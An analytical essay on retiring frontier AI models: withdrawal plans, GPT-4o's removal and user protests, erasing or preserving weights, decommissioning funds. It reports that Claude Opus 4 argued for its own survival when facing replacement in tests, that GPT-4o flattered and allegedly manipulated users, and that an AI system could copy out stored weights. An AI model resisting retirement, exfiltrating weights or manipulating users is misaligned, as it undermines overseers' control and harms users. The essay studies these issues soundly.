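The paper borrows the rest of its plan from cybersecurity. Before any incident, the developer decides what would trigger a response and who may order it, and arranges fallbacks for customers. It then monitors how people use the model, carries out the response when needed, and afterwards repairs the model and reviews what happened.

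They illustrate this with an imaginary company that raises the hourly limit on requests to its model. The higher limit makes autonomous agents much more practical, and some people use them for a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for almost everyone, but exempts customers it had approved in advance, such as emergency services. It calls other safety-critical customers to help them switch to a fallback.

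The order of June 2026 required a response of the first kind, a restriction on a group of users. Anthropic had no reliable way to apply it by nationality, so it had to use the fifth kind. Perhaps the most practical lesson for a retirement plan is that a developer wanting to withdraw a model from some users without cutting off the rest has to build that ability beforehand. One drawback is that checking every user's nationality would mean collecting more personal information from all of them.

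In the imaginary case, the company itself decides that there is a problem. The real dispute was between a developer and a government that disagreed about the danger, and an internal response plan could not have resolved it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that developers have commercial reasons to avoid withdrawing a model, since they would lose revenue and reputation while competitors carry on. Their framework excludes models whose weights are already public, because the developer could not enforce any of these restrictions.

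### The repeated withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, on the day it launched GPT-5. Ordinary users who depended on the model protested, and paying subscribers got it back within days. According to OpenAI (2026), some of them had said they needed more time to move important uses, such as developing creative ideas, to another model.

According to Nairametrics (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, assured users that they would get ample notice of any later retirement. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. Developers had 91 days' notice before OpenAI closed chatgpt-4o-latest, a version in the API, on 17 February. This was about six times as much notice as it gave people who talked to the model every day in ChatGPT. The notice periods in OpenAI's documentation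 are meant to give developers time to test and change their software.

OpenAI let business, enterprise and education customers keep GPT-4o inside their custom chatbots for longer, until 3 April 2026. It scheduled the oldest API version to close on 23 October 2026 and the last two dated versions on 14 January 2027. In March 2026, then, GPT-4o was retired for some users but still available to others, and the full withdrawal will have taken about 17 months from the first attempt.

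OpenAI justified the February date by saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) put this at about 100,000 people, using an estimate of 100 million daily users. Campaigners objected that the figure understated demand, because ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically and free users couldn't select GPT-4o at all. The percentage is therefore weak evidence of how many people would have chosen GPT-4o if it had been equally easy to select.

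Protests over GPT-4o's withdrawal went on for months. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that a petition to keep the model available had 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026. On 28 February, more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters with several hundred paper cranes. Some campaigners later asked OpenAI to release the weights or at least promise not to delete them. A petition for release under a non-commercial research licence had only 472 signatures.

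These users' loss was partly practical. Some autistic users had relied on GPT-4o to sort out their feelings and put them into words. Others valued its relaxed, warm manner, and some considered it a partner. 量子位 also describes a January 2026 study of nearly 1,500 posts about the model, which found both people whose work had come to depend on GPT-4o and people who saw it as a unique companion. A sample of posts can show what kinds of attachment exist, but not how common each is among all users, since people who switched without regret had little reason to post.

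There was also a case for withdrawing GPT-4o sooner. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update that had made the model flatter users and go along with plainly dangerous decisions. Families began suing the company in August, and seven more lawsuits in November alleged that the model had emotionally manipulated users over long conversations. One critic quoted by VentureBeat argued that the campaign to save GPT-4o was evidence of the problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement.

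Users' attachment to a model does not prove that it harms them. People also get attached to things that help them, and the posts and petitions do not show which is the case. Attachment does make it difficult to decide how much notice to give before a withdrawal. Long notice gives users time to adjust, but it also prolongs any harm the model is doing to some of them. A retirement plan could partly address this by setting different notice periods for routine and safety-related withdrawals, as OpenAI's API policy already does. It would be harder to predict before training which models people will become attached to.

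### What remains after access ends

Withdrawing a model also ends derivatives that the developer hosts. A fine-tuned OpenAI model, for example, stays on OpenAI's platform and shuts down with the model it came from. The customer can't always make a new one, because OpenAI has been phasing out self-service fine-tuning, and even active customers will lose the ability to start new jobs on 6 January 2027. Derivatives whose weights are outside the developer's control, such as a model distilled from the original and run elsewhere, continue to work.

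Software that depends on a withdrawn model can fail immediately or, worse, keep running with slightly different results. On OpenAI's developer forum, one person worried that losing an image model would break a game's visual identity. Another was looking for archived outputs, logs and benchmark data from a withdrawn version of GPT-3.5. Once a model is withdrawn, nobody can produce new outputs from it unless the developer has kept the weights and is willing to run them.

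Decisions that people made with a model's help also outlast it. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, uses the term for the institutional, social and technical remnants that persist after an organisation stops using an AI system. He divides them into six types:

- **Legitimacy:** the public goes on distrusting the institution.
- **Accountability:** nobody takes responsibility for putting things right.
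- **Capability:** staff have lost the skill to do the work themselves.
- **Data:** the system's classifications remain in the organisation's records.
- **Procedure:** people still follow routines designed around its outputs.
- **Equity:** those it treated unfairly still bear the consequences.

His main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 to 2019 the tax authority used an algorithm that flagged possibly fraudulent claims and treated dual nationality as a risk factor. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and youth-protection services removed more than 1,600 children from their homes. The government resigned in January 2021, well after the authority had stopped using the algorithm. Later that year, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

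The harm is well documented, but both officials and the algorithm caused it, so the case does not show how much of it a shutdown plan for the software would have prevented. Frimpong's other example, an experimental recruiting tool at Amazon, is weaker. Amazon abandoned the tool after the software learned to penalise CVs containing the word "women's". He suggests that the tool may have affected later hiring, but concedes that there is no evidence that it did. Neither system was a frontier model, although companies now use frontier models for similar decisions.

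Frimpong proposes a decommissioning protocol with thirteen steps, numbered 0 to 12. The organisation first defines what will trigger withdrawal, then preserves the system's outputs and a record of the decisions they led to. It documents what the system was meant to do and how people actually used it, and reviews incidents and near misses. Next it checks its data, routines and staff skills for lasting effects of the system, and looks for damage to public trust and to the people affected. It then gives those people a way to challenge past decisions, names someone responsible for the remaining risk, and makes repairs. Finally, it tells the public what changed and records the lessons.

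Frimpong doubts that many organisations would follow the protocol voluntarily. A company that followed it honestly would produce evidence for anyone who wanted to sue it, while competitors that kept quiet would avoid that risk. He therefore suggests that regulators or large customers require the protocol, with some legal protection for organisations that report their failures in good faith, as aviation has for incident reports.

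Most of these steps fall to the organisation that used the model. Anthropic or OpenAI cannot inspect a tax office's routines or retrain its staff, and before training neither would know that the tax office would become a customer. In its retirement plan, a developer could commit to giving notice and letting customers export their records before access ends. The tax office would need its own plan for the decisions it had already made.

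## Deleting, storing or publishing the weights

After withdrawing a model, a developer can delete the weights, store them, or publish them for anyone to download. Only storage lets the developer change its mind later, because nobody can bring back a model after erasing every copy, or recall one after publishing it.

| End state | What the developer does | What this prevents | Main cost | Reversible? |
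|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure deletion | Erases every copy, or destroys the keys to encrypted copies | Later theft or reuse of those copies | Researchers, courts and users lose the model | No. The developer could train a similar model, but not the same one |
| Sealed storage | Keeps a few encrypted copies, preferably offline | Public use of the model | Someone has to guard the copies for as long as they exist | Yes |
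| Open-weight release | Puts the files online | Loss of the model if the developer fails or loses interest | The developer gives up control over how people use it | No |

### Finding and erasing every copy

The usual guide to erasing data is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST published the latest revision on 26 September 2025. Sanitising a storage device means making it infeasible to access its data with a given level of effort, so the right method depends on who might try to access it. For a frontier model, that could include a foreign intelligence service.

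The final version refers readers to other standards for most technical details. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, the draft from July of that year, describe three methods:

- **Clear.** The owner overwrites the data with ordinary commands. This defeats someone who has only ordinary software.
- **Purge.** The owner uses special commands built into the device, or another technique that defeats even an advanced laboratory. The device may still be usable afterwards.
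- **Destroy.** The owner melts, burns or otherwise ruins the device so that no laboratory can recover the data.

Overwriting works poorly on flash drives. A drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage might make only 900 available to the user, and it moves data around to spread the wear. Pieces of an old weight file can therefore survive where the user can't overwrite them. Shredding has also become less reliable as manufacturers pack more data into each device, and Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against it for all but the least sensitive data.

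None of this helps with a copy that the developer has forgotten. The developer needs a complete inventory of copies and then has to deal with each one. Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that an organisation knows where its sensitive data is, ideally from the earliest phase of a system's life, and warn that otherwise it will probably lose control of some of it. They also recommend choosing the method of erasure and documenting it in the system's first security plan, because the choice of hardware determines which methods will work. Planning disposal at the start is therefore already ordinary advice in computing, though their guide is written for American federal agencies and is optional for other organisations.

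A developer normally can't physically access a cloud partner's drives, which may also hold other customers' files, so it can't purge or shred them. The draft suggests that the only workable option may be to encrypt the data and later destroy the key.

### Destroying the key

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key, a short secret number, can read it. If the owner destroys every copy of the key, the scrambled file remains, but no one can read it. This method, called cryptographic erasure, typically takes a fraction of a second, however large the file.

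Applied to a model, it might work like this:

1. Before the training run, the developer sets up its cluster so that every version of the weights is encrypted before it reaches a drive.
2. It gives each cloud partner a copy with a separate key, so that it can later cut off one partner without affecting the rest.
3. It records where every key is, including backups and any "wrapping" keys that encrypt other keys.
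4. At retirement, it destroys all the keys and keeps a record of having done so.

Destroying an encryption key reliably deletes a model's weights only if they were encrypted before they were first saved. Suppose a developer trains for two months, saving unencrypted versions along the way, and encrypts only the finished weights. Destroying the key later makes the encrypted file unreadable, but does not affect the earlier versions, their backups, or the fragments they left in the hidden parts of flash drives. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on this method if sensitive data reached a device before encryption, or if nobody knows whether it did.

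To use cryptographic erasure on a frontier model, a developer has to set up encryption before the training software first saves the weights. This is probably the best technical argument for planning disposal before training, even though the developer can decide years later whether to delete the model.

The method fails if even one backup of the key survives, and a company that has spent heavily on a model will want backups. Processors also normally need the weights in readable form to run the model, so someone with enough access to a running machine could copy them without the key.

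The encryption also protects the weights only until someone can break it. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that by 3 December 2026 American security agencies and eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, were urging a rapid move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Quantum computers mainly threaten the methods for exchanging keys, and are much less of a threat to the ciphers that normally protect stored files. But someone who has kept an encrypted copy can wait for a weakness to be found. If a model is very dangerous, the developer should probably destroy the keys first and then erase the encrypted files.

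### Proving deletion to an outsider

Inspectors can check a site with radiation detectors at the end of nuclear decommissioning, but no instrument can detect a copy of a model on a portable drive. The NIST draft includes a sample certificate for recording what an organisation erased and how, but a dishonest organisation could fill it in as easily as an honest one.

Computer scientists have worked on a stronger kind of evidence since 2010, when Perito and Tsudik introduced the first software-based protocol for secure erasure, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025). An inspector's computer sends the device a block of random data as large as the device's entire memory. The device has to store the block and send it back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that holds all of it has no room for anything else. Under the condition given in *Secure Memory Erasure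 in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019), every successful run must include a moment when the device's memory exactly matches the inspector's data, and that data must be as large as all the memory the device can write to.

Sending enough data to fill a device's memory is slow. In 2011 Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs found a way to send only a short random value, from which the device computes the data itself.

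Until 2019, all the software-based protocols assumed that the device was isolated during the test. If the device can contact another computer, that computer can produce the right answers while the device keeps its old data. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents three protocols that are provably secure even when the device has outside help. They are particularly relevant to cheap devices, for which more elaborate protection is too expensive.

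Nobody appears to have published a proof-of-erasure protocol for AI weights. The main problem, which a faster protocol would not solve, is that a proof of erasure covers only one device. A developer could copy the weights to a new drive before running the protocol on the old one, and the proof would still be valid. To rule this out, the inspector would need to know about every device that could hold a copy.

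If an independent auditor had watched the developer set up the encryption before training, and had checked the register of copies from then on, seeing the keys destroyed would give a regulator much stronger evidence that no usable copy of the weights remained. The auditor would still have to trust that nobody had made an unencrypted copy while the model was running.

### What deletion cannot reach

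The developer's register does not include stolen copies of the weights, and the developer may not even know they exist. The developer also cannot delete published weights or distilled models, which remain usable after it has erased all its own files.

Radioactive material is easier to deal with than model weights. If someone stole part of a contaminated steam generator, the site would have less of it, whereas weights can be stolen by copying them. Much of the radioactivity also decays by itself. After fifty years, less than one per cent of the cobalt-60 is left, although some nuclear waste lasts far longer. Delaying dismantling can therefore make the work safer, but an intact weight file will run just as well in fifty years as it does today.

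An old model may still become relatively less dangerous as better models spread and people improve their defences. But nobody can calculate how quickly this would happen, and some abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, remain dangerous even when the model is obsolete and other models have them too.

### Orders to delete a model and duties to keep it

American regulators already make companies delete models, for reasons unrelated to retirement. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, first did so in 2019 in the case of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had illegally collected data from Facebook users. The order covered any algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from the data, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). In January 2021 the commission gave Everalbum, a photo company, ninety days to delete models it had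 developed with illegally collected user data. A 2023 settlement required Ring, Amazon's camera company, to delete algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, counted five such cases by then.

According to *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, other regulators and private litigants around the world have since begun to seek such deletion orders, including in cases where the company did not collect data unlawfully. Supporters believe that the orders deter companies and stop continuing harm. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, acknowledges these benefits but considers the remedy seriously flawed. The remedy can be disproportionate, because if "in part" means any part, a developer could have to delete an entire frontier model over a tiny amount of unlawful data.

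The FTC may be losing interest in deletion. In March 2026 one of its commissioners, Mark Meador, said that people viewed it as one of "the more extreme measures", though he kept the option open, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*.

He was speaking on the day the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid. In 2014 OkCupid had given about three million users' photos to Clarifai, an AI company, which trained facial-recognition models on them. The settlement brought no financial penalty, and the FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reported that Clarifai nevertheless said in April 2026 that it had deleted both the photos and the models. Clarifai certified the deletion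 of the photos to the FTC and told the office of a member of Congress about the models, according to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026). The evidence for both deletions was the company's own word, and they came twelve years after it received the photos. Any derivatives that customers had made in the meantime would be hard to trace without records from the time.

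A developer may also have a legal duty not to delete weights. In the United States, a company that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic evidence, and courts can penalise it for failing to. In 2025 a federal court hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted. The same duty could presumably cover weights when a dispute is about how a model behaves. For example, the families suing OpenAI over GPT-4o may want experts to test the version their relatives used.

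A retirement plan that promised to delete the weights on a fixed date could force a developer to either break the plan or destroy evidence in a pending court case. The plan would need an exception that keeps the weights in sealed storage until the court no longer needs them.

### Reasons to keep the weights

Others besides courts might need an old model. After an accident, investigators can use logs to see what a model did, but they need the weights to find out whether it would do the same again, or what it would have done with slightly different instructions. Researchers want old models to compare with new ones, and some users, such as GPT-4o's, want their old model back.

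On 4 November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment also covers models that it uses extensively inside the company from that date on. It doesn't mention versions saved partway through training, or models that Anthropic trained but never deployed. The fate of the weights if Anthropic went bankrupt is a separate problem. Anthropic described the commitment as a small, cheap first step that avoids irreversibly ruling out any options.

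Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it. Staff ask the model about its development and use, record any preferences it expresses about future models, and store the transcript and their analysis with the weights. The company does not promise to act on those preferences. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the model's answers about its retirement were mostly neutral but included requests for a standard interview procedure and for more help for users who would miss a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published *Adapting to new model personas after deprecations*, a page of advice for those users.

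Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process, in January 2026. Anthropic said in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it would keep the model available to all paying users of its chat service, and to developers on request. During the interview, Opus 3 had expressed interest in sharing its "musings" outside conversations with users, so Anthropic set up a newsletter for it. Employees review the essays and post them without editing, and Anthropic says it will rarely veto one. It has not promised to keep other models available, because the cost of doing so rises roughly in line with their number.

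By the definitions used here, Opus 3 has been neither withdrawn nor retired, because any subscriber can still use it. A regulator would have to decide whether a model in this position has reached its end state.

### Model welfare and the case against deprecation

Anthropic's most speculative reason for preserving weights is model welfare, the possibility that a model has experiences or preferences that matter morally. Nobody knows whether any current model does, but storing the weights costs little, so even a small chance of preventing a serious wrong might justify it.

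It is less clear how much a model would benefit from being stored. A file on a disconnected drive isn't computing anything. If a model has experiences, they presumably occur while it is running, and storage only preserves the option of running it again.

Some of the strongest critics of deprecation agree that storage is not enough. *On Deprecations* (Tessera and Janus, 2025), a paper from the research group Anima Labs, assumes that companies will preserve the weights and objects to the loss of public access. A company that can bring a model back may never do so. Even if it does, Anima Labs argues, storing the weights won't have kept the model's users from moving on or the communities around it from dissolving.

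The group also makes a safety argument. Companies train new models partly on text about old ones, including accounts of how developers treated them. If those accounts describe companies discarding models that had objected, later models may learn to see their developers as adversaries.

Starlight (2026) developed this argument on behalf of Anima Labs in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, dated 20 November. (Alignment means getting AI systems to act as people intend.) She described the essay as unfinished, and the group's founders had not reviewed it. She argues that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to their own deprecation, and that newer ones are significantly less so. But she suspects that the newer models have adapted psychologically to an unhealthy relationship with the company that made them, and that this has damaged them.

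That last step is the weakest, because aversion would also drop if Anthropic's training had worked. The company has said that part of the solution is to train models to respond more positively to being replaced. If both strong and weak aversion count as signs of harm, no result could count against the theory, so it needs independent evidence of the damage. A model's statements about its retirement are hard to interpret in any case. Anthropic concedes that answers in its interviews can depend on the context and on whether the model trusts the company.

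In Anthropic's fictional test scenarios, some models misbehaved when they faced replacement. Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival, particularly when its replacement did not share its values, but it strongly preferred to use ethical means when they were available. Preserving the weights might make such misbehaviour less likely, although Anthropic has not published a test showing that it does.

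The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, takes the welfare argument seriously but rejects this one. He argues that if a company has to adopt a policy because an AI might otherwise do something dangerous, it should never have built and deployed that AI. This is reasonable advice about what to build next, but it is less useful for models that already exist, which the company has to retire somehow.

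### The danger of keeping them

Haggstrom also argues that some models should be deleted. He imagines Anthropic discovering after release that a model has extremely dangerous abilities in biological weapons, cyberattacks or self-improvement that earlier tests had missed. Withdrawing the model from service might not be enough, because an outsider could steal the stored weights, or an AI system could copy them out. Anthropic's commitment has no exception for such a case, and he concludes that the company should not have made the commitment.

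Deleting an old model's weights would add less safety if the developer also runs a more capable successor. The developer must already protect that successor on machines connected to the internet, and a thief would normally prefer it to an old model in offline storage. Anima Labs similarly argues, about old models still in service, that the newest models are the bigger threat for the most dangerous uses. Deletion helps most when the old model has a dangerous ability or a fault that its successors lack. Even then, the developer still has the code, data and staff to train a similar model.

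Deleting the weights stops whoever later controls the company from running the model, which better locks cannot do. New managers, or a government with the legal power to demand the weights, could restart a stored model that the people who withdrew it had considered too dangerous to run.

But deleting weights quickly also has risks. If Anthropic had deleted Fable 5's weights in June, it could not have restored the model in July. As a compromise, one of Haggstrom's readers suggested keeping a dangerous model for a time in an offline, high-security facility where researchers can study what went wrong, then deleting it on a set date. Cryptographic erasure would suit this arrangement well, since the final step is to destroy a few keys. Someone would still need the authority to enforce the date if the researchers asked for more time.

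Under the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), developers of the most advanced models commit to protecting them against theft and unauthorised release. This duty continues after a model is withdrawn from service, until its parameters, meaning its weights, "are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". Of all the rules discussed here, this clause comes closest to defining an end state for a model, though the commitment does not explain what counts as secure deletion.

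The code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it a strong incentive that regulators will presume signatories to be complying with the EU's AI Act. (The code itself is more cautious: following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.)

The code exempts developers from the security commitment for any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. As published models improve, this exemption should eventually cover almost any stored model, which makes it the closest thing in the code to radioactive decay. The exemption makes sense if thieves want general ability, since they could get that for free from a published model. It makes less sense for a model with one unusual and dangerous skill, unless regulators compare that skill separately.

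### Publishing the weights

Publishing the weights solves some of the problems of storing them. The model survives if its developer fails, researchers can study it without asking permission, and users can keep running the version they like. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (NVIDIA, 2026), an industry letter, argues for openness more generally on the grounds that outsiders can study, modify and improve what they can download.

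The campaign for GPT-4o is the most sustained attempt to get a company to retire a model by publishing its weights. *Open Source GPT-4o*, a petition on behalf of neurodivergent users, describes the model as assistive technology and points out that Elon Musk's xAI released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 and Grok-2.5 in August 2025. Damore (2026), in *Open Source GPT-4o Petition*, reported 1,234 signatures on 14 February, the day after OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT.

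In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the March 2025 version under a licence that allows almost any use. In October a campaigner proposed that OpenAI archive retired models as a general policy, publishing the finished weights but keeping its data and training methods secret. OpenAI had not responded to the campaign by 11 October, according to 量子位.

The coalition argued that publication would be safe because OpenAI had rated GPT-4o a low risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomous action in its August 2024 assessment. This is decent evidence about those dangers, but it concerns an earlier version than the one the coalition wants published. In the same assessment, OpenAI rated the model's ability to persuade people through text just inside the medium category, and that risk is closer to the emotional manipulation alleged in the lawsuits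 against the company. If the allegations are true, publication would leave the model permanently available to vulnerable users, without monitoring by OpenAI.

Publishing the weights removes other controls too. Anyone with the weights can train the model to strip out its refusals and can distil it as much as they like. When a model is available only through its developer's service, the developer can look for customers who are distilling it. Anthropic says it has cut the rate of illicit distillation by more than 90 per cent.

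Under the EU code, a developer's duty to secure a model ends when the weights are published, just as it does when they are deleted. This makes publishing a moderately risky old model cheaper than storing it properly, which could encourage companies to put such models online. Signatories must still judge a model's systemic risks acceptable before making it available, so the code does not permit them to publish a dangerous one.

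Many of the people who want GPT-4o back might not be able to run it even if OpenAI published its weights. By the petition's estimate, the model has between 200 and 500 billion parameters. At two bytes each, that is 400 to 1,000 gigabytes, far more than the memory of a home computer. Compression could cut this to perhaps a quarter, with some loss of quality. Most users would still depend on a company to host the model, and that company could withdraw it too.

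## Releasing the compute and paying for retirement

Clearing the site of a closed nuclear reactor costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so regulators make the owner set money aside while the plant is still earning revenue. An AI developer needs no such fund to release the processors that ran an old model, because their owner can use them for a newer model as soon as the old one stops. Storing the weights also costs very little. Money set aside in advance would mainly help with guarding the weights after a developer had gone bankrupt.

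### The minimum fund for an American reactor

In the United States the minimum comes from a formula in the NRC's *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning*, which is section 50.75 of its regulations. For a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, with a thermal power of P megawatts, the minimum in millions of 1986 dollars is:

75 + 0.0088 × P

Thermal power is the reactor's heat output, about a third of which becomes electricity. The formula applies to reactors between 1,200 and 3,400 megawatts. Smaller reactors use the figure for 1,200, and larger ones have a flat minimum of $105 million. Boiling-water reactors have a similar formula with higher numbers.

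To bring the result up to date, the operator multiplies it by:

0.65 × L + 0.13 × E + 0.22 × B

L, E and B are the current costs of labour, energy and waste burial as multiples of their level in January 1986. The weights are each item's share of the total in 1986. Short and Toyooka, in *Report on Waste Burial Charges*, trace them to engineering studies of two reference reactors, one of each type. Burial, for example, made up $22.5 million of the $103.5 million estimate for the pressurised-water reactor, or about 22 per cent. (Labour also includes materials and services, and energy includes the fuel for transporting waste.)

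Take a 3,000-megawatt reactor in the Midwest, in a state with no disposal site of its own to use:

1. The 1986 minimum is 75 + 0.0088 × 3,000, or $101.4 million.
2. For 2024, L is 3.34, E is 3.373 and B is 12.405, so the multiplier is 5.339.
3. The minimum in 2024 dollars is $101.4 million × 5.339, or about $541 million.

These factors come from a draft of Short and Toyooka's manual, but the final ones must be very close. The draft factors give $561 million for the largest pressurised-water reactors in the Midwest, and the NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Operating Power Reactor Licensees* lists $559 million for each of the two such reactors at Braidwood, Illinois.

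Burial costs have risen much faster than wages, and in this example they now account for just over half of the total. They also depend heavily on which disposal site will accept the waste. American states have formed groups, called compacts, that share disposal sites and can refuse waste from elsewhere. The same reactor would have a very different minimum in another state:

| Location and disposal site | L | B | Minimum in 2024 dollars |
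|---|---|---|---|
| Midwest, using sites in Utah and Texas | 3.34 | 12.405 | $541 million |
| Texas, using the Texas site | 3.20 | 6.650 | $404 million |
| South Carolina, using only the South Carolina site | 3.20 | 39.197 | $1,130 million |

An operator in South Carolina can avoid most of the extra cost by sending its less radioactive waste to Utah, which brings the minimum back down to about $541 million.

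Anyone who knows the reactor's power and the published factors can easily check the formula's result, but the formula is less useful as a forecast. Kock (2026) explains in *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings of the 2025 Decommissioning Funding*, a report to the NRC's commissioners, that the amounts "do not represent the actual cost of plant decommissioning" but should cover most of it. Operators can instead submit an estimate for their own site, provided it is no lower than the formula amount. At Beaver Valley, in Pennsylvania, one reactor has a site-specific estimate of $921 million, while the formula gives $550 million for the other.

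The formula also covers only the radioactive clean-up. Looking after the spent fuel and clearing ordinary buildings cost extra. For example, Holtec, a company that dismantles closed reactors, took over the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey in 2019. It had spent $777 million by the end of 2025 and expected to spend another $237 million. According to Holtec Decommissioning International's *Report on Status of Decommissioning Funding for Reactors* (2026), only about 60 per cent of that total is for the work needed to end the licence, and another 35 per cent is for spent fuel. These shares are approximate because the total adds together dollars from different years. Holtec needed an exemption from the NRC to use the decommissioning fund for the other work.

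The NRC derived its formula from large reactors, so it doesn't suit small ones well. In July 2026 the agency proposed letting certain new reactors use a design-specific estimate lower than the formula amount, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

### Keeping the money out of the operator's hands

An American operator can pay the whole cost of decommissioning into a separate account before the plant starts, or build up a fund through regular payments. It can also buy a guarantee from a bank or insurer, or rely on its parent company if the parent passes a financial test. A bank or insurer that won't renew its guarantee must give 90 days' notice. If the operator then fails to find an acceptable replacement within 30 days, the bank or insurer has to pay the full amount into a trust, so the operator can't quietly let the cover lapse when it runs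 short of money.

Most of these rules protect the money from the operator. Under the NRC rules, a fund must be separate from the operator's assets and outside its administrative control. If the operator isn't a regulated utility, whoever invests the fund may not buy shares or bonds of any company that owns a nuclear power reactor. Otherwise, an accident that made the industry's share prices collapse could also wipe out the money for closing its plants.

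A decommissioning fund can start almost empty. At the end of 2024, Vogtle 3 had been running for little more than a year, and its fund held $39 million against a minimum of $549 million. The reactor has about 37 years left on its licence, and the NRC projects that further payments and investment growth will raise the fund to $996 million. An operator may normally assume that its investments will grow by up to 2 per cent a year after inflation. At 2 per cent, the money doubles in 35 years. Across all 94 operating reactors, the funds held about $84 billion, and Kock reported no shortfalls.

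This method needs a long and fairly predictable working life. If a frontier model stays in service for 12 to 25 months, a fund has no time to build up through investment growth, and the model might be withdrawn in its first week, as Fable 5 was. If regulators wanted money set aside for a model's retirement, the developer would have to pay it in before training or provide a guarantee.

### The Sizewell C fund

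Britain's arrangement for Sizewell C protects the money more thoroughly, largely by making electricity consumers pay. NLFAB's *Annex 3 Assumptions* sets out the terms the government told the board to expect, so the final contracts may differ in places.

Each November the operator tells the energy regulator how much the operator must pay in the next financial year to the separate company that holds the fund. The regulator must add that amount in full, plus the fund company's running costs, to the station's permitted revenue. The operator then pays a monthly instalment into an account that it can use only for contributions to the fund. If its electricity sales bring in less than the permitted revenue, it receives the difference, and if they bring in more, it pays back the excess. Contributions continue during an unplanned shutdown.

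Neither the operator nor the government should be able to control the fund company once it exists. NLFAB's *Annex 6 Guidance Analysis* found that the Sizewell C plan met this requirement. It also explains that the operator largely bears the risk of poor investment returns at Hinkley Point C, whereas at Sizewell C poor returns lead to higher contributions, and the station's permitted revenue rises to cover them. This makes the fund safer but probably gives the operator less reason to worry about its size.

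The decommissioning target starts from the higher of the technical plan's two cost figures, the P80 estimate of £9.2 billion, which has an 80 per cent chance of being enough. The government then adds 25 per cent for contingencies, which it can raise to 40 per cent. At 25 per cent, the total is £11.5 billion in 2022 money, before spent fuel and any investment growth. Per reactor, that is more than ten times the NRC's minimum for the Midwest example. Sizewell's reactors are larger, and the two figures don't cover the same work or allow for the same risks, but the gap shows how much the required sum depends on what a regulator decides to count.

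If the operator becomes insolvent, only two reserves come before the fund company in the queue of creditors, one for making the site safe and one for safety-critical running costs. Section 56 of the Energy Act 2008 overrides any insolvency law that would stop the protected money from going to decommissioning. If the station lost its economic licence while the fund was still short, the operator could keep collecting money for up to ten years, and the government would pay any remaining shortfall. After sixty years of operation, the government can take over the station, its fund and its liabilities for £1.

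One weakness of the funding plan is that it doesn't adjust automatically if the station closes early. NLFAB found that the plan contains few rules for changing it. The minister could still negotiate a solution, and the flexibility may be useful. But a plan for an AI model would have to handle early closure better, because developers often can't predict how long a model will last.

### Taking a model off its processors

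Releasing the compute is mostly routine work for a company that runs large clusters. It would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers stop sending new requests to the model and let the ones in progress finish.
2. They shut down the software that serves it, which frees the processors' memory.
3. They delete the copies of the weights on nearby drives, which the developer keeps there so that a restarted machine can load the model quickly.
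4. They return the machines to a shared pool, or end the reservation if the developer rents them from a cloud company.

The third step matters most for security. Drives keep their data when the power goes off, while processor memory normally loses it. If a machine leaves the developer's control with weights still on its drives, the next user might be able to recover them.

A cloud reservation can also outlast the model. If the developer commits to pay for a year of capacity and withdraws the model after eight months, it will want to run something else on the machines for the remaining four.

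Developers have a strong incentive to do all this promptly because, as Anthropic has said, the cost of serving models rises roughly in line with the number of models. Each model needs its own set of weights in the processors' memory. Suppose a model has two trillion parameters at two bytes each, which takes four terabytes, and each processor has 200 gigabytes of memory. One copy then needs at least 20 processors, even if only a few people use the model. At an assumed $3 per processor per hour, that costs about $526,000 a year. Keeping a second copy in case the first fails would double the cost.

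Ten old models of that size would cost ten times as much, and serving many users at once would take far more processors. The expense is small next to a large developer's budget, but it produces nothing the company can sell to most of its customers. Engineers also have to keep the old software working and fix its security flaws.

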